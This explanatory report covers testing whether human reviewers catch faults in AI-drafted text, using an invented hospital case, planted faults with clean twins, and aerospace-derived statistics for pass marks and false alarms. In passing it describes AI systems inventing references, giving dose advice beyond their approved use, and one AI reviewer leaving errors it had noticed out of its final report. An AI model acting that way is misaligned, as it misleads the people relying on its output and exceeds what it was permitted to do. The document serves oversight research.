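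A test with realistic prevalence would avoid this problem, but at a prevalence of 2%, it would need 1,000 drafts to include 20 faulty ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 80 hours. Telling reviewers in a shorter test that faults are rare at work may not be enough. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations that people form from experience affect their searches differently from expectations based on instructions. A reviewer who has just found faults in five of ten drafts will probably look for one in the eleventh, even after being told that faults are rare at work.

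## How is a test for one failure mode built?

To test whether reviewers catch a particular failure, an organisation gives them drafts that contain the failure in known places, along with similar clean drafts, and counts what they flag. No published test of human reviewers seems to combine all the steps below. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents, but notes that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review such work at AI companies. Many of the methods come from experiments in which language models were the reviewers, so they may not work as well with people.

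In this invented example, eight pharmacists and librarians at a hospital check AI-drafted summaries of medical research before ward doctors read them. Each summary is about 200 words and cites three articles. The hospital has approved the AI system to summarise published studies, but not to recommend treatments or doses.

### A rule that two experts apply alike

The hospital first has to write each failure as a rule:

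| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A full search finds no work that matches the cited title and authors. |
| Unsupported causal claim | The draft says that one thing changes another, but the cited study did not assign people to groups at random, or it showed no effect. |
| Exceeded intended use | The draft tells readers what treatment or dose to give. |

The causal rule is strict, and some experts would object to it, but reviewers can apply it consistently. Two experts should then apply the rules separately to a few dozen real drafts. If they disagree about a draft, the rule needs to be rewritten and tested again on new drafts.

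Specific rules seem to help. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents. They defined 15 types of error, each with an example of wrong and right wording. Three experts checked each planted error and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89).

Agreement was much lower in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025), where three researchers judged whether changes to a paper had made its reasoning unsound. Their agreement was only 0.20 on a similar scale, partly because some read the inserted word "significant" as a statistical claim. The hospital will face the same problem with "may reduce", so its rule should say whether that phrase counts as a causal claim, and here the team decides that it does.

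### Collecting drafts and planting faults

The test material should come from the system the reviewers check. Experts go through a sample of recent drafts and keep any that contain one of the three failures. These natural faults are the most realistic items available, but there may be too few of them. They also exclude any fault the experts overlooked, so they may be easier to find than the average fault.

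The hospital can make the remaining items by planting faults in sound drafts. The simplest method is to strengthen a claim by hand. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* put ten errors into each manuscript by breaking reporting guidelines, which list what a study report should state.

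A language model can produce more test items. Dycke and Gurevych had a model identify a paper's main finding and classify it. If the finding was a correlation, the model rewrote it as a causal claim. It reversed the direction of causal claims and removed the conditions from conditional ones. He et al. started from errors that experts had seen in real documents and had GPT-4o write similar errors into suitable passages.

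The hospital could use the same approach for causal claims. For fabricated references, it could take examples from drafts the team has already rejected, as long as the reviewers who rejected those drafts don't take the test. For output that exceeds the system's intended use, it could ask the system questions that invite advice, much as Weissman and colleagues did with emergencies, and use the resulting advice in the test.

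Each item should contain only one fault. If a draft has an invented reference and a recommended dose, a reviewer who finds one may send the draft back without looking for the other. But planting one fault can require several edits, because the rest of the text has to agree with the new claim. Dycke and Gurevych made an average of 2.6 edits per altered paper for this reason. If the hospital's draft says a treatment "prevented" infections and two lines later says the cause is unknown, a reviewer can spot the contradiction without looking at the study. The item would then test careful reading instead of the ability to judge evidence.

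### Making the clean twin

Each faulty draft needs a clean version that is otherwise identical. Without it, testers can't tell whether reviewers reacted to the fault or to something else about the draft. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) used this design to test ChatGPT with a chemistry report. Each altered report was supposed to change exactly one fact, but some differed in more than one way. One had both a new volume and a new label, which makes it harder to tell which change ChatGPT noticed.

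The twins should also match in length, tone and number of references, because some people treat these as signs of quality, as Oliveira and colleagues found with their own evaluators. If the planted sentence reads differently from the machine's prose because a person wrote it, the same person should rewrite a sentence in the clean twin without changing its meaning.

Dycke and Gurevych used harmless edits similarly. They made control versions of each paper by changing the spelling, grammar or layout, then compared the reviews that AI systems wrote. The reviews changed about as much after harmless edits as after damaging ones. If they had compared only the original and damaged papers, they might have mistaken some of this variation for a response to the faults.

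### Checking the items and grading their difficulty

Before the test, experts who didn't write the items should try to find the faults with the same tools that reviewers have. He et al. told their experts to delete a planted error if the altered sentence was actually correct, if it introduced another error, or if nobody could tell from the document that it was wrong. The hospital has to extend the last rule to outside sources. If the library doesn't subscribe to a journal and the abstract doesn't describe the method, reviewers can't find out that the study was observational, so missing the error wouldn't be evidence about their ability.

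A small trial run can show how difficult each item is. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes one in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists were asked to "identify any problems" in a software specification with three planted errors. All three noticed the ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed the security flaw, and nobody fully identified the logical contradiction. The hospital should run its trial with pharmacists and librarians from outside the team, because an item that is easy for a statistician may be hard for them.

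Difficulty also depends on what kind of knowledge a reviewer needs to find the fault. He et al. had two second-year finance students check 100 of the study's documents. The students found 61% of the errors that required only general knowledge to spot, such as an impossible date, and about 45% of those that required financial knowledge or a comparison of several passages. These figures are rough because only two students took part.

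The hospital can grade items as easy, medium or hard by how many people find the fault in the trial run, then put a similar mix in each set. It should keep an item whose fault nobody found if the experts could find it with the reviewers' tools, because removing all such items would leave only faults that people already catch.

### One item for each failure

The table shows the sentence that differs between each faulty draft and its clean version, followed by the scoring key. For this example, we assume that the article by Dunne and Abbott exists and that the one by Marsh and Keller does not.

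| | Fabricated reference | Unsupported causal claim | Exceeded intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty draft | "Patients who switched early to antibiotic tablets went home a day sooner (Marsh and Keller, 2022, *Journal of Ward Medicine*, 8, 112–119)." | "Getting up on the day after hip surgery prevented chest infections." | "Patients over 75 on your ward should start on half the usual dose." |
| Clean twin | The same sentence, citing "Dunne and Abbott, 2021, *Journal of Ward Medicine*, 7, 64–71" | "Patients who got up on the day after hip surgery had fewer chest infections." | "Patients over 75 in this trial started on half the usual dose." |
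| Where to check | Library databases and the journal's website | The methods section of the cited study, which used hospital records | The statement of intended use |
| Right location | The reference | "Prevented" | The whole sentence |
| Right reason | No such article can be found | Nobody assigned patients to get up, and weaker patients may have stayed in bed | The hospital hasn't approved the system to recommend doses |
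| Adequate action | Find a real source for the claim, remove the claim, or return the draft | Describe only the difference between the groups, or return the draft | Remove the sentence, or return the draft |
| Not a catch | Correcting the page numbers; deleting the reference but keeping the claim | Changing "prevented" to "may have prevented"; criticising the sample size | Checking that the dose is right; changing "should" to "could" |

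The half dose matches the one used in the trial, so the recommendation may well be sound. The match is deliberate, because a pharmacist could otherwise reject the sentence for a wrong dose without having thought about what the system is for.

### Running the test

Reviewers should use their normal software and sources in the test, which an organisation can usually arrange safely with a copy of the system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate environment for trying out AI on 6,941 real patient messages without touching live medical records. People who tried it asked for more information about the patients to judge the output, and they needed some knowledge of Python to open it. Problems like these would lower reviewers' test scores for reasons unrelated to their ability.

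Removing personal details from test material can also remove evidence that a reviewer needs. The software that Gleason and colleagues used to mask names sometimes masked medications too, so it could hide the drug in a draft about doses. The hospital can avoid this problem because its research summaries contain no patient details. However, it has to avoid giving reviewers a folder of the cited articles, because the fabricated one would be missing.

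The time limit should come from records of ordinary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used electronic record audit logs to study how staff handled AI drafts, and similar logs can show how long each check took. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If those 20 seconds are the 7% in the title, a reply without a draft took just under five minutes.

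Logs may count a draft that stayed open over lunch as an hour of work, so the median time is a better guide than the average. If the median is six minutes per draft, the hospital can give reviewers an hour for every ten drafts. The time limit should apply to the whole batch, as deadlines at work usually do.

The instructions should say only "Check these summaries as you normally would." Reviewers know that they are taking a test but not which faults it contains. (Testing them secretly during live work raises separate questions.)

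For each failure, the hospital prepares six pairs of drafts, each with a faulty version and a clean twin. Four reviewers get the faulty versions of pairs 1 to 3 and the clean versions of pairs 4 to 6, and the other four get the reverse. No reviewer sees both versions of a draft, but the team reviews both. Across the three failures, each reviewer gets nine faulty drafts and nine clean ones.

The organisers mix these with 72 ordinary drafts, which experts have also checked. Each reviewer gets 90 drafts, which take nine hours to review and can be spread over two weeks of normal shifts. One draft in ten contains a planted fault. That rate is probably still higher than reviewers see at work, but much closer to it than if half the drafts were faulty. These numbers only illustrate the layout and are too small for a firm verdict on any one reviewer.

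### What counts as a catch

Reviewers mark any passage they think has a problem, explain the problem in a few words, and then correct the draft, return it or approve it. The response counts as a catch only if the location and reason are right and the action is adequate. Reviewers should write the explanation themselves, because a menu of possible faults would reveal what to look for.

A test is more useful if it records separately whether the reviewer notices an error, reports it and corrects it. An AI reviewer called *ProReviewer* (2026) identified some planted errors in its working log but left them out of its final review. Lavinda found that ChatGPT recognised that one experiment's scale was wrong, but then based its corrected calculation on the wrong chemical. A pharmacist could likewise recognise an unsupported causal claim and replace it with another unsupported one.

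Software can count edits automatically, but the count can overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because people edit drafts for many reasons. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all AI drafts before sending them. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, counting every edit as a catch would have given a detection rate of 55% to 65% instead of about 33%.

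The next table shows the same problem in the hospital's results for fabricated references. Each of the eight reviewers checked three faulty drafts and three clean twins, so each column covers 24 reviews.

| What the reviewer did | Faulty drafts, of 24 | Clean twins, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited anything | 17 (71%) | 16 (67%) |
| Edited or questioned the reference | 11 (46%) | 5 (21%) |
| Said that the work does not exist | 8 (33%) | 1 (4%) |
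| Said so and took adequate action | 7 (29%) | 1 (4%) |

If any edit counts as a detection, the detection rate is 71%, but reviewers edited the clean twins almost as often, so d′ is only 0.12. Under the full rule, the detection rate is 29% and d′ is 1.18. The reviewers can tell real references from invented ones to some extent, but they miss most of the invented ones.

A false alarm means claiming that the clean twin contains the failure being tested. Style edits and reports of other real faults don't count. The organisers should also record how long each review took. A reviewer who approves a draft with three references after 20 seconds can't have looked them up, even if all three are real.

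Markers should practise on invented answers first. Dycke and Gurevych similarly tested their measurements on an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw. The measurements clearly picked up the difference, which made it more credible that the real AI reviewers had missed the flaws. The hospital could mix a few model answers with the real ones and check that its markers score them correctly. The markers shouldn't know which reviewer wrote which answer.

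### Finding out why reviewers missed a fault

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review can exist in name only. The item checks ensure the evidence is available. Two further rounds with the same reviewers can help distinguish a lack of time from a lack of skill or suspicion.

In one round, reviewers have no time limit. If they now catch many more faults, time was a large part of the problem. In the other, the normal limit applies but the instructions name the fault, for example "Some of these summaries may cite articles that don't exist." If reviewers now catch it, they had the skill but weren't looking for that fault. The hospital's results might look like this:

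| Faults caught, of 24 | Normal conditions | No time limit | Told what to look for | Likely main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | 7 | 8 | 20 | Lack of suspicion |
| Unsupported causal claim | 6 | 16 | 9 | Lack of time |
| Exceeded intended use | 5 | 6 | 7 | Lack of skill, or an unclear statement of intended use |

Given these results, the hospital could add a compulsory reference check, give reviewers more time to read the studies, and find out whether reviewers understand what the system is for. A general course on AI might not help with any of these.

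Reviewers with no time limit may still stop after six minutes, so the hospital has to check that they used the extra time. They may also need both more time and a hint, so the hospital should try the two together before deciding that they lack skill.

False alarms matter too. If reviewers had also wrongly flagged 12 of the 24 real references after the hint, up from one, their d′ would have fallen from 1.18 to 0.97, even though they caught 20 fabricated references instead of seven. The hint would have made them more willing to flag references but no better at telling which were fabricated. If they had wrongly flagged only two, d′ would have risen to 2.35.

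The round with the hint has to come last, because reviewers can't forget the hint. Half of the team can do the untimed round before the normal one and half after it, so that practice doesn't favour either round. Lavinda's test shows why order matters. ChatGPT detected three of five faults when asked for a routine evaluation, and the other two after a message saying that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. The third request in the same conversation was for a line-by-line audit, but there were no faults left to find, so the result doesn't show what the audit would have found on its own.

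Each round needs new drafts, and the team should rotate the sets so that an easy set doesn't always fall in the same round. With six pairs per failure in each of three rounds, the hospital would need 54 pairs. It could save effort by running the extra rounds only for failures that reviewers often miss under normal conditions.

### Comparing detection with AI awareness

The hospital can also give reviewers a short quiz on general AI awareness. It might ask whether language models can invent references, whether they always give the same answer to the same question, and whether confident wording means a statement is correct. The quiz should come after the last round, because asking about invented references earlier would give reviewers a hint.

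The organisers then compare each reviewer's quiz score with their results for each failure. Suppose one librarian answers all ten questions correctly but catches none of the three fabricated references, while a pharmacist answers five correctly and catches all three. The hospital would be wrong to use the quiz to choose between them. Eight reviewers are too few, though, to estimate how closely awareness and detection are related in general. If everyone gets nearly full marks, the hospital can't use the quiz to tell reviewers apart, however much their detection rates differ.

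Adding one or two practical questions would make the comparison more informative. A reviewer who knows that models invent references may not know that a working DOI can lead to a different article from the one cited. If so, a lesson on checking references might help more than another on how AI fails.

### When planted errors are unlike real ones

Reviewers may find planted errors easier or harder than those the system makes itself. One way to check is to compare miss rates on the two kinds. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for this:

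ρ = miss rate on the system's own faults / miss rate on planted faults

If the hospital's reviewers miss 75% of natural fabricated references and 50% of planted ones, ρ, the ratio of the two miss rates, is 1.5, and the planted items make review look better than it is. Ghanem intended the ratio to show whether a system and its reviewer share blind spots, but has not tested it in an experiment. A high value could also mean that the planted faults are cruder than the natural ones. Either explanation gives the hospital a reason to use more natural faults. The natural faults in the comparison have to come from a thorough expert check, because any that the experts missed would make ρ too low.

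Using software to select planted errors can make them less realistic as a set. For separate training material, He and colleagues kept a planted error only if two language models both identified it. This quickly removes unclear items, but in a test of people it would also leave out faults that software can't find, and the hospital may need human reviewers most for those faults.

Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that their constructed errors probably differ from those in real papers. They argue that a system that fails on constructed errors will also fail on real ones, while success on constructed errors guarantees little. Success guarantees little for human reviewers too. But failure on constructed errors implies failure on real ones only if the constructed errors are no harder, so the two still need to be compared.

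### Faulty clean items, leaks and disputed answers

A clean twin may contain a fault that nobody intended. The system wrote most of the text, so a draft with a sound causal claim could still cite a non-existent article elsewhere. A reviewer who flagged the citation would be right, but it might be scored as a false alarm. Experts should check the whole draft for all three failures and correct any unintended ones in both twins. If several reviewers flag the same passage in a clean twin, the organisers should check it again before scoring anyone.

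Reviewers who work in one office are likely to leak test items to each other. Someone might mention "the fake antibiotics paper" at lunch, for example. The hospital can ask people not to discuss the drafts, have everyone finish within the same two weeks and withhold the answers until the last round is over. Ghanem recommends keeping such material confidential and replacing it regularly. File names, dates and tracked changes can also reveal which drafts someone has altered.

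Reviewers may also recognise the original text. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains that the trial at *The BMJ* used published papers, but the researchers removed the authors' names and other identifying details. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used papers from 2004 to 2007, which its trainee doctors were unlikely to have read. The hospital can use recent drafts that it never sent to the wards. It should also keep its invented references off the internet, because they could look real if a search engine indexed them.

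Even with clear rules, some reviewers will dispute an answer. One might say that the study of hip patients adjusted for how ill they were, so "prevented" is justified. The hospital's rule settles this case, because the researchers didn't assign patients at random. If the rule doesn't settle a dispute, an expert who doesn't know which reviewer raised it should decide, and the organisers should rescore everyone's answers to that item. The organisers should also count the items they dropped because experts disagreed. If they dropped a third of the causal claims, the test covers only the clearer cases, and reviewers will probably do worse on the rest.

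## How many test items are needed, and what should count as a pass?

A reviewer who catches 29 planted faults out of 29 has shown, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of faults of that kind. Few reviewers would manage this, and some who failed would be good enough for the job. How strict the test should be depends on how many missed faults the organisation can tolerate. Most methods for working this out come from inspecting aircraft and spacecraft parts. The figures below for the hospital and its reviewers are invented, or calculated from invented ones.

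### How many faults get through

Suppose the hospital's reviewers check 5,000 AI-drafted summaries a year and 2% contain a fault. If the reviewers miss 40% of those 100 faulty summaries, 40 reach the wards.

The hospital may decide that it can tolerate only 10. The reviewers then have to catch at least 90 of the 100, so the required detection rate is 90%. In general:

required detection rate = 1 − tolerable number of misses / (documents × prevalence)

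If the limit is 20 missed faulty summaries, reviewers have to catch 80%, and if it is 5, they have to catch 95%. These figures are only accurate if the estimate of prevalence is. If 3% of summaries are faulty instead of 2%, reviewers have to catch 93% to let only 10 through. Halving the number of faults before review, for instance by running a reference checker first, would lower the required catch rate from 90% to 80%, and may well be easier for the hospital than finding people who catch 90%.

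An invented reference might waste half an hour of a doctor's time, whereas advice to give the wrong dose could injure a patient. Someone has to decide how many of each the hospital will accept, because statistics can't determine those limits.

### A test that allows no misses

The simplest test passes only reviewers who catch every planted fault. If a reviewer's true detection rate is p and each item is a separate chance to succeed or fail, the probability of catching all n items is pⁿ. The hospital wants a reviewer who catches only 90% of faults to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so 0.9ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of items:

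n = ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up

For 90%, this is −2.996 / −0.105, or 28.4, so the test needs 29 items.

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Faulty items, all of which the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

*Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, from the standards organisation ASTM, explains that the aerospace industry uses the 29-item version to qualify inspectors who look for cracks in metal parts. ASTM bases this version on the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact way to calculate confidence limits for the true success rate from a count of successes.

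The 95% means that a reviewer who catches 90% of faults or fewer will pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that a reviewer who passed catches at least 90% of faults. The 5% limit applies to each attempt separately. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% and may try three times, with new items each time, has a 13% chance of passing at least once. If all eight of the hospital's reviewers catch exactly 90% and each takes the test once, the chance that at least one passes is 32%.

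A score of 90% is much weaker evidence. If the pass mark were 27 out of 30, a reviewer who catches only 80% of faults would pass about 12% of the time. Even a score of 28 out of 29 (97%) shows only that the reviewer's true catch rate is at least about 85%.

A test that allows no misses fails many good reviewers. Someone who catches 95% of faults on average will catch 29 out of 29 only about 23% of the time (0.95²⁹), and someone who catches 99% will still fail one time in four. Engineers face the same problem when they test crack inspectors. Koshti (2017), in *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration*, looks for the smallest flaws that can go into the test while leaving an acceptable chance of passing. A hospital could similarly raise the pass rate by using faults that are easier to spot, but a pass would then not show whether a reviewer can catch subtle ones.

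### Allowing a miss or two

A longer test can allow a miss without becoming easier for weak reviewers to pass. Demonstrating a 90% catch rate takes 46 faults if one miss is allowed and 61 if two are. The table shows the chance of passing each version.

| True detection rate | No misses in 29 | At most one miss in 46 | At most two misses in 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
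| 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% | 32% | 41% |
| 98% | 56% | 77% | 88% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% | 98% |

The extra items mainly help reviewers who are well above the standard. A reviewer who catches 95% will probably fail all three versions, because it takes a lot of evidence to tell 95% from 90%. If the hospital thinks its reviewers are at about that level, it could set the standard at 80%, and a 95% reviewer would then pass the 14-item test about half the time.

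To save effort, ASTM also describes a two-stage test that starts with 29 items. An inspector who misses only one may be given 17 more. Finding all of those brings the total to 45 out of 46, which ASTM treats as showing a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. By direct calculation, however, someone who finds exactly 90% of cracks has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.5% chance of passing at the second, about 7% in total. Giving everyone all 46 items and allowing one miss keeps the figure below 5%. The difference is small, but it grows if an organisation keeps adding items until a favoured reviewer passes, so the organisation has to fix the rules for a second stage in advance.

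### What a small test leaves uncertain

A test can also aim to estimate a detection rate, with no pass mark. The result should then come with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that would make the observed score unsurprising. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of an online handbook from the US standards agency, gives the Wilson method:

interval = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

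Here p̂ is the observed proportion, n is the number of items or people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, for example, 13 misses among 20 physicians is a miss rate of 65%, with a Wilson interval of about 43% to 82%. Similar physicians might therefore miss fewer than half of such errors or more than four fifths.

Many people use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which works badly for small tests. If a reviewer catches 20 faults out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies that the reviewer could never miss one. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for calculating intervals on thousands of simulated tests with known true rates. Even with 100 items, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of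 the time. They recommend the Wilson method or a Bayesian one. They studied tests of language models, but the arithmetic is the same for a person who gets each item right or wrong.

The hospital's example test gave each reviewer three faulty drafts for each type of failure. If a pharmacist caught all three fabricated references, the interval for her catch rate would run from 44% to 100%. This suggests that she can catch them, but it isn't enough evidence for the hospital to approve her responsibly.

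### A pass mark for each failure

Suppose a reviewer catches 100% of fabricated references, 100% of unsupported causal claims and 40% of drafts that exceed the system's intended use. The average is 80%, so with an overall pass mark of 80%, the hospital would approve the reviewer despite their missing most of the advice it never authorised the system to give.

The calculations also require a separate test for each type of failure. ASTM points out that the binomial formula assumes the same chance of success on every item, and that this chance differs between types of defect. Bowyer and colleagues likewise argue against treating results from different sub-tasks as one large sample. If the hospital mixes ten items for each of its three failures, it has three tests of ten items, each too small to demonstrate even an 80% chance of success.

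Each failure can have its own standard, based on how often it occurs and how much harm it does. The hospital might divide its 100 faulty summaries like this, assuming that none contains more than one failure:

| Failure | Faulty summaries a year | Tolerable misses | Detection rate required | Test items, no misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | 60 | 6 | 90% | 29 |
| Unsupported causal claim | 20 | 4 | 80% | 14 |
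| Exceeded intended use | 20 | 1 | 95% | 59 |

Dose advice is much less common than invented references, but it needs the longest test because the hospital will tolerate only one miss. The reviewer who scored 40% on dose advice would let through 12 summaries containing it each year.

Altogether the reviewer has to catch 102 planted faults. If one draft in ten is faulty, as in the example test, that takes 1,020 drafts and, at six minutes each, about 102 hours. A reviewer who catches 98% of each type of failure would pass all three tests only 13% of the time. Few organisations will test every reviewer this way. The hospital could put more faults into fewer drafts, but reviewers would then come to expect them. It could also test individuals only on the most harmful type of failure, or accept a lower standard and reduce the number of faults in some other way.

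Items that test for the same failure can also differ in difficulty. A reviewer who catches every easy fault and half of the hard ones has a one in eight chance of a perfect score if three of the 29 items are hard, and almost no chance if 15 are. A pass therefore applies only to faults that are, on the whole, about as hard as those in the test. The hospital should choose the mix before anyone takes the test, and include enough hard items to match what the system produces.

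### A limit on false alarms

A detection rate means little without a limit on false alarms. As Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, point out, an inspector who calls everything a flaw detects 100% of flaws. A reviewer could pass all of the tests above by returning every draft. (The measures d′ and c separate this kind of readiness from ability, but a pass mark has to limit what reviewers actually do.)

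Most flags can be wrong when faults are rare, as with the invented reviewer whose criterion rose at work. The share that are correct follows from the prevalence P, the detection rate D and the false alarm rate F:

share of flags that are correct = P × D / [P × D + (1 − P) × F]

At 2% prevalence, with that reviewer's 60% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, 11% of flags would be correct. Over the hospital's year, the reviewer would raise 60 correct flags and 490 wrong ones. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1.2%.

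The hospital can set the limit on false alarms as it did for misses, by asking how many it can handle. If its staff have time to follow up about 150 a year, the false alarm rate must not exceed 3%. The formula for the no-miss test also applies here, with "correctly passes a clean draft" replacing "catches a fault". To demonstrate a rate of at most 10%, a reviewer has to pass 29 clean drafts without a false alarm. Demonstrating a rate of at most 3% takes 99 clean drafts, and at most 1% takes 299.

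NASA's engineers accept weaker evidence on false alarms than on misses. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing at least 60 unflawed sites, with no false alarms, when the inspector reports only whether there is a flaw. This demonstrates a false-alarm rate of at most about 1%, but with only 50% confidence. The engineers considered 200 sites, which would demonstrate a rate of at most about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but thought that number conservatively large.

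A hospital could reasonably make the same compromise. At work, someone follows up each flag, so staff will soon notice if there are too many false alarms, but they may never discover a missed fault. Clean drafts will also rarely be in short supply. A test with 29 faulty drafts in 290 contains 261 clean ones, provided that experts have checked them all.

### Approving a person or approving a review step

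So far the question has been whether one reviewer is good enough. An organisation may instead want to know whether its review step works regardless of who is on duty.

For "special" inspections of spacecraft parts, NASA requires every inspector to demonstrate the required detection rate. For "standard" inspections, it relies on a study of a sample of inspectors and then lets other qualified inspectors work without individual tests. Parker and colleagues recommend at least 10 inspectors for such a study, chosen at random from those who might do the job. They warn against picking the best inspectors, because their results would not represent those of their colleagues. The published standard is the flaw size at which 90% of inspectors should be able to demonstrate a 90% detection rate, so it allows for weaker inspectors as well as average ones.

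They also say that differences between inspectors may matter as much as differences between flaws. Older studies handled this in opposite ways. One from 1973, which helped set NASA's standards, used 420 cracks but only five to seven inspectors per method. That design gives good information about which cracks are hard to find but little about how much inspectors vary. The US Air Force used many inspectors and few flaws, and one published analysis of its data covers 98 inspectors and 52 flaws.

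If one pharmacist catches 29 faults out of 29, the hospital has 29 pieces of evidence about her but, in effect, only one about the team, because her seven colleagues might all do worse. Adding their results doesn't solve the problem if the analysis ignores who gave each answer. Suppose eight reviewers each check 20 faulty drafts and catch 20, 20, 19, 18, 18, 17, 14 and 10, for a total of 136 out of 160, or 85%. Treating these as 160 independent answers gives a confidence interval of 79% to 90%. An interval based on the spread of the eight individual scores runs from 71% to 99%, and is more appropriate if the hospital wants to know about reviewers it has yet to hire.

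Even that interval is rough. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with several questions about the same passage, and found that the usual correction for such clusters failed in small samples. They recommend Bayesian methods for clustered data. Answers in a review test can cluster by draft as well as by reviewer, because everyone may miss the failure in an unusually hard draft. A hospital with results like these would do well to ask a statistician.

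To test its present team, the hospital can more simply send each of 29 different faulty drafts to a reviewer picked at random, just as it might distribute the work. Each draft is then a separate trial of the review step, and catching all 29 would demonstrate a rate of 90% for the step as a whole. The average reviewer would see only three or four faulty drafts, so the result wouldn't justify approving anyone individually. It would also no longer apply if the team changed or the hospital began to distribute the work differently.

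An acceptable average for the review step can hide a serious weakness. If five reviewers catch every fault and three catch 60%, the team's average detection rate is 85%. But if those three do all the weekend reviews, 40% of the faults in weekend drafts get through.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of faults will both miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4) only if their misses are independent, meaning that a fault one reviewer has missed is no harder than usual for the other to catch. Misses probably aren't independent when the reviewers do the same job. If neither looks up references, both will miss the same convincing fake reference. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved the draft may also read it less carefully.

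Engineers who estimate human error have a standard method to allow for this, which Yang and Park describe in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. It recognises five levels of dependence between one person's action and the next, from zero to complete. The higher the level, the more the chance of a second error rises towards 100%. At the "low" level, it rises by 5% of the gap between its original value and 100%. The table applies this idea to the two reviewers.

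| Effect of the first reviewer's miss | Second reviewer's miss rate on those drafts | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 40% | 16% |
| 5% of the way to certainty | 43% | 17% |
| Half of the way | 70% | 28% |
| All of the way | 100% | 40% |

The method's developers seem to have chosen its values without supporting data, so a hospital shouldn't rely on picking a level. It can measure how often two reviewers miss the same faulty drafts by giving both the same set, without letting either see the other's decision. If each misses 20 of 50 drafts and their misses are independent, about eight drafts should get past both. If 14 do, the pair lets through 28%, with an interval of about 17% to 42%. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision at work, the test has to allow this too, or it will probably overstate how well the pair performs.

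A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If either reviewer can return a draft and each wrongly flags 10% of sound drafts, together they wrongly flag up to 20%, or 19% if their false alarms are independent. Over the hospital's year, two independent reviewers would reduce missed faults from 40 to 16 but increase the number of sound summaries sent back from 490 to 931.

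## Does passing the test predict what a reviewer catches at work?

A test can help show which reviewers are better, but it probably overstates how much they catch at work. The best evidence comes from airport screeners. Those who spot more of the fictitious weapons that software adds to X-ray images also find more of the real weapons that testers try to smuggle past them. But they find a smaller share of the real weapons than of the fictitious ones. No published study seems to make this comparison for people who review AI drafts.

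### Why a test may flatter reviewers

A pharmacist who takes the hospital's acceptance test knows that someone will mark her answers, so she may look up references that she would accept without checking at work. The test also contains a higher share of faults than her normal work. Both differences would raise her score, and their effects are hard to separate. For example, the radiologists who missed fewer cancers in a test session than in normal work knew that they were in a study, but they also saw far more cancers in the session.

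One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of knowing about a test. Godlee and her colleagues told only some of their peer reviewers about the study, and those reviewers did about as well as the rest. This may not carry over to AI drafts, because peer reviewers always expect an editor to read their report, whereas a pharmacist who approves a draft may expect nobody to look at it again. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, considers it plausible that tests with planted flaws overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

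The hospital could measure the gap by planting similar faults in live work without saying which drafts contain them. If its reviewers caught 24 of 30 faults in the test and 15 of 30 at work, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but if they caught 18 at work, it could well be. The comparison wouldn't show whether the reviewers tried harder in the test or caught more because faults were more frequent there, but the hospital mainly needs to know the size of the gap.

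### Fictitious weapons at airports

Many airports use a system called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. If she suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added it. If it did, she examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

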